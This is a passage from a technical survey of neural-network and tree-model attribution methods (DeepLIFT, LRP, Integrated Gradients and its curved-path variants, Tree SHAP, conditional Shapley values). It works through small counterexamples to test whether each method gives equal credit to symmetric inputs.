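| Method | Direct network | Two-step network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| LRP (α=1, β=0, no biases) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| IG | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
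| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Basic LRP | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The function is symmetric, and the inputs have equal values and equal baseline values, so the result (1/3, 2/3) violates symmetry preservation. A completeness check would not reveal the problem, because the shares still add to 1. If the engineer had put x₂ through the inner ReLU instead, the shares would have been (2/3, 1/3).

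### Why average slopes do not combine

Sundararajan and colleagues say such failures occur because the chain rule for derivatives does not hold for discrete steps. However, their formula describes a single chain in which g feeds h and h feeds f. There the change in h cancels, so the rule holds as long as h changes. The rule can fail when several signals meet at one neuron.

In the two-step network, h and x₂ both feed into the outer ReLU. As the inputs move along IG's straight line, h stays at 0 for the first half and then rises as fast as x₂. The output rises only in the last quarter, when h and x₂ are rising at the same rate, so they should get equal credit. DeepLIFT uses only the start and end values, so it cannot account for h's late start.

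*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* proves that the Rescale rule is equivalent to applying IG one layer at a time. At the last layer, IG moves h from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2 along a straight line. On this line x₂ moves twice as fast as h, so it receives twice the credit. But h and x₂ can't follow this line if the inputs move from (0, 0) to (2, 2) at equal speeds.

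Sundararajan and colleagues' own example uses two networks that agree for all inputs:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The function is not symmetric, so the example does not test symmetry preservation.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley value. In the threshold example, the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2) because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. DeepLIFT matches this in the direct network but is off by 1/6 for each input in the two-step network.

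Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, for signals that cancel each other. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂), built as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. RevealCancel separates the positive and negative changes that reach the ReLU and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they could be added. This is a Shapley calculation inside one neuron, and it gives each input half of the output.

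RevealCancel does not remove the asymmetry in the two-step network. It treats positive and negative changes separately, but all the changes in this network are positive, so it gives the same (1/3, 2/3) as Rescale. The rule averages over orders within a neuron, but the asymmetry comes from how the neurons are connected.

### Gradients stay symmetric, but may not add up

The plain gradient gives each input the function's partial derivative with respect to it, taken at the point being explained. If the function is symmetric in two inputs and they have equal values, their derivatives are equal wherever the gradient exists. The proof for IG uses this fact as one step, but the plain gradient has no baseline, so it does not require equal baseline values. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input's value, so it also preserves symmetry.

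Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. In the two-step network, the outer total is 1. h contributes 1 to it and x₂ contributes 2, so basic LRP gives h a relevance of 1 and x₂ a relevance of 2. The inner total, x₁ − 1, is also 1, and x₁ contributes 2 to it, so x₁ also receives a relevance of 2.

The attributions (2, 2) add up to 4, but the output is 1, and the biases account for the difference. The single bias of −3 in the direct network receives −3, and the two biases in the two-step network receive −1 and −2. Basic LRP keeps the inputs equal by giving the biases a share that the user never sees.

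Equal scores can also be useless. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁ + x₂ until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1), both derivatives are 0, so the gradient, gradient times input and basic LRP all give (0, 0). DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros gives (1/2, 1/2). Resetting one input at a time has the same defect as the gradient. The function acts like OR when the inputs are 0 or 1, so resetting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both inputs score 0.

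Biases also account for the differences between most of these methods. In a ReLU network with no biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the output. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, and IG from a baseline of zeros equals gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT equals basic LRP in this case. All four methods then agree, and they treat symmetric inputs equally wherever the gradient exists.

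The α=1, β=0 rule can violate symmetry even without biases. For non-negative inputs, an engineer could build the sum x₁ + x₂ as

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁).

At (1, 1), the two ReLUs output 3 and 1, so the result is 2. The second ReLU contributes negatively, so the rule passes all the relevance to the first. That relevance is then split 2 to 1 between the inputs, which gives x₁ an attribution of 4/3 and x₂ 2/3.

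Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method, has a similar problem. It calculates gradients but discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. Here it discards the signal of −1 to the second ReLU and returns (2, 1). *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) includes it among the methods it calls implementation invariant because they rely only on gradients of the whole function. The example contradicts this, since the ordinary gradient of x₁ + x₂ is (1, 1).

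Between basic LRP and the α=1, β=0 rule lies a family of rules with a setting γ, which gives extra weight to positive connections. Pahde and colleagues note that γ = 0 corresponds to the basic rule and that the α=1, β=0 rule is the limit for large γ. For the sum built in this way, raising γ moves the attributions steadily apart:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeepLIFT, or LRP with γ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
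| LRP with γ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| LRP with α=1, β=0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 1 |

### Batch normalisation and the attempt at a standard form

Real networks come in equivalent forms for ordinary engineering reasons. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function with different sets of weights, and that training may end at any of them. Batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales signals to make training more stable, also gives rise to equivalent forms. After training it is a fixed linear step, which an engineer can leave separate or merge into the layer next to it without changing any output.

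*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that merging a normalisation step with an adjacent linear step can change the scores of LRP rules that follow only positive weights. For example, suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ by first normalising x₁ to u = (x₁ − 1)/2 and then calculating 2u + x₂ + 1. At (2, 2), 2u contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2. The α=1, β=0 rule without biases divides the output of 4 in that ratio, giving 4/3 to x₁ and 8/3 to x₂. If the two steps are merged, the network computes x₁ + x₂ directly and each input receives 2.

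Pahde and colleagues call this kind of merging canonization, because it rewrites the network in a standard form before attribution. They extended it to more complicated networks, including DenseNets, where each layer feeds many later ones and a ReLU often separates the normalisation from the next linear layer. In their tests on image classification and visual question answering, canonization generally improved the explanations, although the effect depended on how quality was measured.

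Canonization removes one source of unequal shares, but it would not help with the threshold function, because neither network contains a normalisation layer to merge. A complete solution would have to convert any two equivalent networks to the same form, even if they use different numbers of ReLUs.

### Decision trees: credit depends on which input comes first

A decision tree tests one input at a time and follows a branch according to the result. The order of the tests is part of the tree's construction, like the wiring of a network. For a tree that computes AND on two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1/4. If the tree tests x₁ first and x₁ is 1, the average rises to 1/2. If x₂ is then also 1, the output is 1.

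The Saabas method gives each input the change in average output at the split on that input. Here x₁ receives 0.25 and x₂ receives 0.5, only because the tree tested x₁ first. A tree that tested x₂ first would reverse the shares. The Shapley value averages over both orders. If an unknown input takes either value with probability 1/2, revealing an input raises the average output by 0.25 when it comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second, so each input receives 0.375.

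Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, present the same case as a medical example. A patient with both fever and cough has a risk score of 80, and any other patient has a score of 0. The average score is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide between the two symptoms. The tree tests fever first, and the Saabas method gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. The Shapley value gives 30 to each.

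They then raise the score by 10 for every patient with a cough. The new tree tests cough first, and cough's Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. Lundberg and colleagues blame the use of a single order. But if the new tree still tested fever first, cough's attribution would rise from 40 to 45. A single order can satisfy consistency if it is the same for every model, as van Batenburg's counterexample showed, but here the order changes with the tree.

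*Gain*, a common measure of an input's importance over a whole data set, has the same bias. It adds up how much an input's splits reduce the prediction error. In the tree for AND, the output's variance is 3/16. The first split removes 1/16 and the second removes the remaining 1/8, so the input tested second again receives twice as much credit.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the fever and cough tree to 34 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were not selected for knowledge of machine learning, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree tested first, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

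This is direct but limited evidence that people tend to blame equal contributors equally. The study used one tree and few participants, and 30 points each is also the easiest answer for someone with no opinion. Still, the order of the questions influenced some participants, and most of those favoured the opposite input to the Saabas method.

### What current tree explainers do

Lundberg and colleagues replaced the Saabas method with Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for Shapley values in trees. It can explain a model of 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. To calculate the average output when only some inputs are known, it follows the tree down from the top. At a split on a known input, it takes the matching branch. At a split on an unknown input, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

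For AND with independent inputs, this gives the correct 0.375 each. If the inputs are correlated, the result depends on the order of the splits. Suppose both inputs are 1 in 45% of the training examples, both are 0 in another 45%, and each is 1 alone in 5%. The function and the data both treat the inputs identically. The table shows the average output under three definitions, for a tree that tests x₁ first:

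| Known inputs | Tree SHAP's estimate | Average over matching examples | Average with unknown inputs drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.475, 0.075) | (0.275, 0.275) | (0.275, 0.275) |

In the last column, the unknown inputs come from the training data regardless of the known inputs' values. Tree SHAP's estimate mixes the two definitions. When only x₁ is known, it uses the share of x₁ = 1 examples that also have x₂ = 1 (90%). When only x₂ is known, it uses the share of all examples that have x₁ = 1 (50%), because the tree records that share at its top. As a result, x₁ receives more than six times as much as x₂, and a tree that tested x₂ first would swap the two amounts.

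In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove that the values from this path-dependent version of Tree SHAP do not converge to those of either of the other two definitions, however large the data set. They also built two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well, yet the method ranks different inputs first for a non-negligible part of the data. They note that lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and with this method the stated factors could depend on the order of the tree's splits.

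Practical models usually add up many trees, and the errors may partly cancel. In the correlated example, if half the trees test x₁ first and half test x₂ first, each input's average is 0.275. But training does not guarantee this balance. Two inputs with identical data offer equally good first splits, and the software may break the tie in favor of the same input each time.

A second version, interventional Tree SHAP, uses the definition in the last column. It compares the input with a set of reference examples and depends only on those examples and the function, so the order of the splits has no effect. It can still give symmetric inputs unequal shares if their values differ in the reference examples, as IG can when it averages over several baselines.

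Both versions remain in use. Sarpong and Commey list them as options in their 2026 survey and note that they give different results when inputs are correlated. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, report that the popular libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. That version is fast because it needs no reference examples, whereas the interventional version takes longer as more are used. Liu and colleagues note that the interventional version uses at most 100 reference examples, and propose a faster algorithm, FastPD, that can use many more.

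The CatBoost library builds trees that it calls symmetric because all the splits at the same depth apply the same test. This regular shape does not make a tree's function symmetric in its inputs, but Filom and colleagues use it to compute interventional Shapley values quickly from the whole training set.

### Tied maxima

Even IG can depend on how the model is built if the function has kinks. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no derivatives where x₁ = x₂, and IG's path stays on that line when the two inputs have equal values and equal baseline values. IG is then undefined, but a program will still return numbers because the software uses some convention for the derivative at each kink.

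A common convention sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0. Suppose the code computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's input is always 0, so the ReLU passes nothing back. All the credit comes from the separate x₂, and the attributions are (0, 1). If the code instead uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, they are (1, 0). The results depend on both the formula and the convention:

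| Derivative of ReLU at 0 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In each of these results, the attributions sum to the output of 1, so the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend cannot detect the problem. Using more steps does not help, because the inputs are tied at every point on the path.

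One way to obtain equal shares is to replace ReLU(z) with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. Its slope at 0 is 1/2 for every α. Both formulas for the maximum then become

ln(e^(αx₁) + e^(αx₂))/α,

which is smooth and symmetric, so IG gives (1/2, 1/2). The output changes by exactly 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though the smooth function is slightly larger than the maximum at both points.

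*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that IG for softplus versions of a network approaches IG for the original as α grows, provided that almost none of the path lies on such kinks. The theorem therefore does not cover tied maxima. Using the limit of (1/2, 1/2) in that case is reasonable and agrees with the Shapley value, which needs no derivatives, but it is an extra choice that does not follow from the definition of IG.

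DeepLIFT's Rescale rule has the same difficulty. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input does not change, so its multiplier would be 0/0. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the derivative when the change is very small, which relies on the same convention and gives (0, 1). RevealCancel gives (1/2, 1/2) because it considers the changes of +1 and −1 separately before they cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues still list the treatment of maximum operations as an open question.

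Most networks compute a maximum with a built-in function or a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of neurons, rather than building it from ReLU. In PyTorch, a widely used library, the function amax divides the gradient evenly among tied values, while max, applied along one dimension, passes the whole gradient to one of them. For a function of two inputs, only the even split preserves symmetry.

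The effect on an attribution map depends on where the ties occur. If a network applied max pooling directly to a uniform grey area, the second convention would give all the credit in each group to one pixel, and the map would show a regular grid of dots unrelated to the image. Many networks instead apply max pooling after a ReLU, where the most common tie is between zeros. If all the values in a group are zero because the ReLUs are off, those ReLUs block the gradient whichever one receives it, so the convention makes no difference.

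## Paths that adapt to the model or the image

Integrated gradients (IG) gives symmetric inputs equal shares because its straight path keeps them equal. But the straight path often produces noisy attributions on photographs, so researchers have proposed curved paths that depend on the model or the image. A path that depends on the model can still treat symmetric inputs equally, but only if the method for computing it does not distinguish between them.

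### Why researchers leave the straight line

With a black baseline, the images along IG's path are darkened copies of the original photograph. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov et al. (2021) examined a photograph for which the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, although the derivatives remained large. Positive and negative contributions cancelled when summed over all pixels but remained in the attributions of individual pixels. The derivatives also tended to be similar along the path, so errors in a background pixel's attribution did not average out.

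Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, found a similar problem in a two-input model that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. The model gives almost the same output throughout each group. Yet IG gave some points much larger attributions than others in the same group, because their straight-line paths ran a long way through the region where the output changes steeply.

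Darkened photographs are also unlike the images the network was trained on, so some methods use a second model, trained to generate realistic images, to keep the path close to real data. This path depends on the training data, so two pixels may change differently along it even if they have the same role in the classifier.

### Fixed paths and computed paths

Lerma and Lucas prove their theorem by taking a path that separates two inputs and constructing a symmetric function for which that path gives the inputs unequal attributions. This argument does not apply to a method that computes its path from the function, because the method can use a different path for the constructed function.

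For example, take a path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) that first raises x₂ and x₃ together and then raises x₁. For x₁(1 + x₂ + x₃), which is symmetric in x₂ and x₃, this path gives those two inputs equal shares. For x₁x₂, which is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, it gives all the credit to x₁. A method that uses this path only for the first function can preserve symmetry in both cases.

The relabelling argument shows when a computed path is fair. Write γ(F, x, x′) for the path that a method computes, and let P swap inputs i and j. Suppose that renaming the inputs only renames the entries of the path:

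γ(F∘P⁻¹, Px, Px′) = Pγ(F, x, x′).

If the three conditions of symmetry preservation hold, the left-hand side equals γ(F, x, x′). The swap therefore leaves the path unchanged, so inputs i and j are equal at every point along it. If F is differentiable along the path, they receive equal attributions for the same reason as on the straight line.

The argument fails if the computation uses information that distinguishes the two inputs, such as a hidden layer or the positions of pixels. It also fails if several paths satisfy the method's criterion and the program picks one arbitrarily.

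### Guided IG: small derivatives first

Guided IG, introduced by Kapishnikov and colleagues, postpones moving the inputs to which the output is most sensitive. At each point, it calculates all the partial derivatives and, among the inputs that have not yet reached their final values, moves only those with the smallest absolute derivatives. The implementation moves the lowest 10% at each step.

For x₁(1 + x₂ + x₃), the derivatives at the zero baseline are 1, 0 and 0. Guided IG therefore first raises x₂ and x₃ together, which does not change the output, and then raises x₁, which increases it by 3. The attributions are (3, 0, 0), whereas IG gives (2, 1/2, 1/2). Both methods give x₂ and x₃ equal credit, though the amount differs between the methods.

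Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry. Symmetric inputs start at the same value, and whenever they are equal, so are their derivatives. Guided IG therefore moves both at the same speed or moves neither, so they stay equal. They note that this does not contradict the uniqueness claim for IG, because an attribution always concerns a given function, and other paths may be fair for that function.

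The proof is valid for their program if the program computes the derivatives exactly. The program moves every input whose derivative is at or below a threshold, so tied inputs move together. A program that sorted the inputs and took exactly the first 10% could move one tied input without the other. For example, both derivatives of the function x₁x₂ are 0 at (0, 0). If such a program moved only x₁ first, the derivative for x₂ would become positive while the one for x₁ stayed at 0. The program would then keep moving x₁ until x₁ reached 1, and x₂ would receive all the credit.

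Even a rounding error can make Guided IG treat symmetric inputs differently. In a large network, the computer may add the same terms in a different order for two symmetric inputs, so their calculated derivatives may differ in the last decimal place. This would change IG's attributions by a similarly tiny amount, but in Guided IG it can determine which input moves first. For x₁x₂, the input that gets ahead then has the smaller derivative, so it moves further ahead.

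Kinks cause a different problem, because the proof also assumes that the derivatives exist. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. If the program goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by moving one input at a time, it calculates derivatives of 0 and 1 when the inputs are tied, so it moves x₁. Now x₁ is larger and the derivatives are 1 and 0, so it moves x₂ until the two are tied again. Each input moves only when its calculated derivative is 0, so both attributions are 0. They are equal, but completeness fails because the output rises by 1. Exact integration along the same staircase would give (1, 0).

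Adapting the path to the function also breaks linearity. Guided IG gives attributions of (1, 0, 0) for the function x₁, (1/2, 1/2, 0) for x₁x₂ and (1/2, 0, 1/2) for x₁x₃. These add up to (2, 1/2, 1/2), but Guided IG gives (3, 0, 0) for the sum of the three functions, x₁(1 + x₂ + x₃).

The results can also depend on the units of the inputs, because the method compares derivatives with respect to different inputs. For (1 + x₁)(2 + x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the derivatives start at 2 and 1, so x₂ moves first and the attributions are (3, 1). If we measure x₂ in units ten times as large, its derivative becomes 10. Then x₁ moves first and the attributions are (2, 2). This matters for a table that contains both ages and incomes, but not for pixels measured on the same scale.

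Guided IG can also stray too far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a version that divides the line into segments and applies the method to each one. Symmetric inputs are equal at both ends of every segment, so this version preserves symmetry under the same conditions. Using segments matters most on medical images. In a test on 165 retinal photographs, the original version scored 0.619 for agreement with doctors' annotations, below IG's 0.833. With 20 intermediate points on the line, the score rose to 0.863.

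### IG²: a baseline computed by the network

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) computes the baseline as well as the path. The method starts from the image being explained and changes it step by step to make the network's internal representation of it more like that of a reference image from another class. By default, this representation is the activations in the second-to-last layer. The final image becomes the baseline, and the method integrates the output's derivatives along the path back to the original image.

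Zhuo and Ge claim that their method does not need to require equal baseline values for symmetric inputs, because equal inputs automatically receive them. This is correct if the representation is symmetric in the two inputs. Suppose the input is (1, 1), the reference is (0, 0.5), and the representation is the single number x₁ + x₂. Each step lowers both inputs by the same amount until their sum matches the reference's sum of 0.5. The resulting baseline is (0.25, 0.25), even though the reference has unequal values.

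The claim that equal inputs always receive equal baseline values is false if only the output is symmetric. Suppose the second-to-last layer contains x₁ and x₂ separately, and the output adds them. The steps now lead straight to the reference, so the baseline is (0, 0.5) and the attributions are (1, 0.5). This doesn't violate symmetry preservation as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, because the baseline values are unequal.

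A hidden layer can also cause a violation when the baseline values are equal. Consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0). A network can compute this function from a hidden layer containing x₁ and x₂, or from one containing 2x₁ and x₂ with the first weight in the next layer halved. In the second network, x₁ has a larger effect on the representation, so it falls faster at first. With very small steps, the path follows the curve x₁ = x₂⁴ until both inputs reach 0. The output is positive only while x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, which on this path is from (1, 1) to about (0.28, 0.72).

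| Hidden layer | Path between (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | straight line | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2x₁ and x₂ | x₁ = x₂⁴ | (0.72, 0.28) |

The attributions in the second row violate symmetry preservation. The two networks also compute the same function, so IG² violates implementation invariance in its usual sense. Zhuo and Ge avoid these conclusions by restating both axioms in terms of the representation. Their symmetry proof assumes a symmetric representation, and they call two networks equivalent only if their representations also match.

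Using the output as the representation would remove the dependence on the hidden layer and guarantee equal treatment. But it would lose some information about how the two images differ, because the second-to-last layer contains far more of that information than the output does.

### Geodesic IG: when several paths are equally short

Salek and Enguehard choose the path by redefining distance so that it depends on the model. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given definition of distance. For a model with a single output, their definition of a path's length is

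L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt,

where ∇F is the list of partial derivatives. The expression inside the bars is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so the length is the total amount by which the output rises and falls.

They argue that symmetric inputs stay equal along a geodesic. Swapping two symmetric inputs turns any shortest path into another path of the same length. If there is only one shortest path, the swap must leave it unchanged, so the inputs are equal throughout. Their proof instead uses a special coordinate system around the baseline, but it still requires a single shortest path.

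Salek and Enguehard's definition of length usually allows many shortest paths. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), every path along which the output never falls has length 1. These paths include the straight line and the route through (1, 0), which gives x₂ all the credit. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that their distance is degenerate, meaning that some movements have zero length, and that geodesics are not unique in flat regions. This example shows that geodesics can also be non-unique where the output is changing.

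The same problem affects their main theoretical result. They propose an axiom called no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. They claim that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. But for 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), every path gives attributions of (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic because the output never falls along it, yet it violates the axiom.

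In practice, the method uses one of two approximations. For models with few inputs, it samples points, links each point to its nearest neighbours, and finds the shortest route through the network. The length of each link is its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it. Unlike the definition above, this counts a steep gradient even when the path moves across the slope. Under this measure, the only shortest path for x₁x₂ is the straight line, with a length of 1, while the route through (1, 0) has a length of about 1.65.

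However, a random sample of points is unlikely to contain the mirror image of every point, so even here the computed route will usually deviate to one side of the line. Adding the missing mirror images may still leave two equally short routes.

Suppose F equals x₁x₂ except for a tall, narrow peak centred on (0.5, 0.5) that is also symmetric in the two inputs. The straight line crosses the peak, so the shortest path goes around it. Every route on one side has an equally short mirror image on the other. A detour through (0.7, 0.3) would give attributions of 0.3 and 0.7, and its mirror image 0.7 and 0.3. No shortest path is symmetric in the inputs, even though the function is. Averaging the attributions over both routes would make them equal again.

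For images, the method starts with the straight line and uses random optimisation to find shifts that keep its points away from steep gradients without moving them too far from the line. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term from the quantity to be minimised, which would draw the path towards steep gradients, but the surrounding text describes the opposite. Because the search is random, symmetric inputs may receive different shifts in any one run. Repeating the search to check for this is slow because each run takes about 14 minutes per image.

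### Spectral IG: a path that depends on pixel positions

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the path from the image and the baseline alone. It treats the difference between them as a grid of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and its singular value measures its strength. The path introduces the strongest patterns first. In natural images, these mostly capture large shapes, and the weaker ones add detail and noise.

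The schedule depends on an overlap setting ω between 0 and 1. A pattern with singular value σ starts to appear at time (1 − ω)(1 − σ/σ₁), where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and is complete after a further time ω. With ω close to 0, patterns of different strengths appear almost one after another. With ω = 1, they all grow together and the method is ordinary IG. The default ω is 0.4.

A 2 × 2 image with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) is enough to test symmetry preservation. With a black baseline, its two patterns have singular values of about 1.618 and 0.618:

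| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Weak pattern | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.45 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top-left and top-right pixels both start at 0 and end at 1, but they take different values in between. With ω close to 0, they pass through 1.17 and 0.72. At the default setting, the weak pattern starts at time 0.37, just before the strong one is complete at 0.4, so the pixels instead pass through about 1.16 and 0.74.

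Suppose the model's output is the product of these two pixels. Spectral IG gives about 0.28 to the top-left pixel and 0.72 to the top-right one, which violates symmetry preservation.

Kim and colleagues state that their method preserves the symmetry of input features, but their proposition concerns flips and rotations of the whole image. It shows that if such a transformation never changes the model's output, transforming the image and the baseline transforms the attribution map in the same way. This holds because flips and rotations do not change the singular values. Swapping two pixels generally changes the patterns, because a pixel's row and column affect how it is grouped with other pixels. In the example, swapping the top two pixels leaves the image, and therefore the path, unchanged, but the path treats the two pixels differently.

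The top-right and bottom-left pixels do receive equal treatment, because reflecting the image across its diagonal swaps them and leaves the other two in place. Tied singular values also cause no problem. They make the decomposition into patterns non-unique, but the tied patterns follow the same schedule, so their sum is the same whichever decomposition the program finds.

A larger overlap would bring the shares closer together. Kim and colleagues tested several settings with a score called DiffID. It measures how quickly the model's confidence rises when pixels are added in order of importance, minus how much confidence remains as they are removed. The table compares the shares in the 2 × 2 example with the scores on a set of pet photographs, using the ResNet18 network:

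| Overlap ω | Shares of the top-left and top-right pixels | DiffID on pet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.28, 0.72) | 0.521 |
| 0.6 | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.363 |
| 1 (ordinary IG) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.379 |

At 0.6, the shares are still clearly unequal, but the method no longer scores higher than IG. In this test at least, the improvement seems to depend on introducing the patterns at different times, which also gives the two pixels unequal shares.

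The spectral path has an advantage over IG for dark objects. The bottom-right pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, so IG must give it zero attribution. On the spectral path, the pixel's value rises to about 0.41 and then returns to 0, so it can receive credit if the model relies on it.

### What the curved paths gain

Each method scored higher than IG in its own paper's main tests on photographs. For Guided IG and IG², the table shows how well the attributions matched the object's location as marked by people, where chance is 0.5. For Geodesic IG, it shows how far the predicted probability fell when the most important pixels were masked, averaged over different amounts of masking. For Spectral IG, it shows DiffID.

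| Method | Test images and network | IG | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | ImageNet, Inception-v2 | 0.655 | 0.712 |
| IG² | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.536 | 0.805 |
| Geodesic IG | 100 images from Pascal VOC, ConvNext | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Spectral IG | ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.342 |

The rows use different measures, images and networks, so readers cannot use them to rank the four methods. The gains also do not always appear in other tests. Salek and Enguehard found that Guided IG scored 0.20 on the Pascal VOC images, slightly below IG's 0.21. Kim and colleagues found that IG² scored below IG on a set of flower photographs with all three networks they tried. With ResNet18, its DiffID was 0.019, compared with 0.177 for IG.

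Computing time differs widely between methods. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG. In Salek and Enguehard's test, IG took about 1 second, Guided IG about 5 and Geodesic IG about 840. They tested only 100 images because of the computing time and reported no confidence intervals.

None of these scores measures whether interchangeable pixels receive equal attributions, so a developer who needs equal treatment has to test for it separately. One way is to run the method on small symmetric functions whose correct attributions are known to be equal.

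## Equal roles in the network, unequal roles in the data: conditional and causal attribution

Most of the methods so far compare an input with a single baseline. Shapley values can instead replace an absent input with values it takes in real examples. Two inputs with the same role in the function may then receive unequal shares because their values follow different patterns in the data. Some researchers regard this as a defect. Others want attributions to reflect the process that generated the data, and have designed methods that deliberately break symmetry to give causes more credit than their effects.

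### Averaging absent inputs over the data

In the earlier Shapley games, absent inputs kept their baseline values. With data, v(S) is instead the average output when the inputs in S are known and the others vary. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three versions, which differ in how they treat the absent inputs:

| Version | Values of the absent inputs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed value each |
| Marginal | those of random examples, whatever the known inputs are |
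| Conditional | those of examples that match the known inputs |

The marginal version is equivalent to drawing many baselines from the data and averaging the resulting Shapley values. If the inputs are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions give the same values, because the known inputs then carry no information about the absent ones.

Take F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with independent inputs that average 0 and 0.5 in the data. The average output is 0.5. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises it by 1, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises it by 0.5, in either order. The shares are therefore (1, 0.5), although F is symmetric and the inputs have equal values.

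Shapley's symmetry axiom still holds because the inputs are not interchangeable players, since v({1}) = 1.5 and v({2}) = 1. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms guarantee properties of the game v, while users care about properties of the model F. They count the unequal shares as a failure of symmetry because a user could wrongly infer that F treats the two inputs differently.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends this kind of result. The shares explain why the output is above average, and an input contributes more when its value is further from its own average. If x₂ had been average, it would have contributed nothing. The fixed baseline (0, 0.5) gave the same shares earlier, and the dispute is again about whether the averages in the data are part of the question or part of the method.

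Both data-based versions, like an average over several baselines, guarantee equal shares if the two inputs have the same value and swapping them changes neither the function nor the data distribution.

### A correlation with a third input

Under conditional attribution, two inputs that play equal roles in the network can receive unequal blame even if their individual distributions are the same. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is evaluated at (1, 1, 0). Each input follows a standard normal distribution, x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₂ is independent of both.

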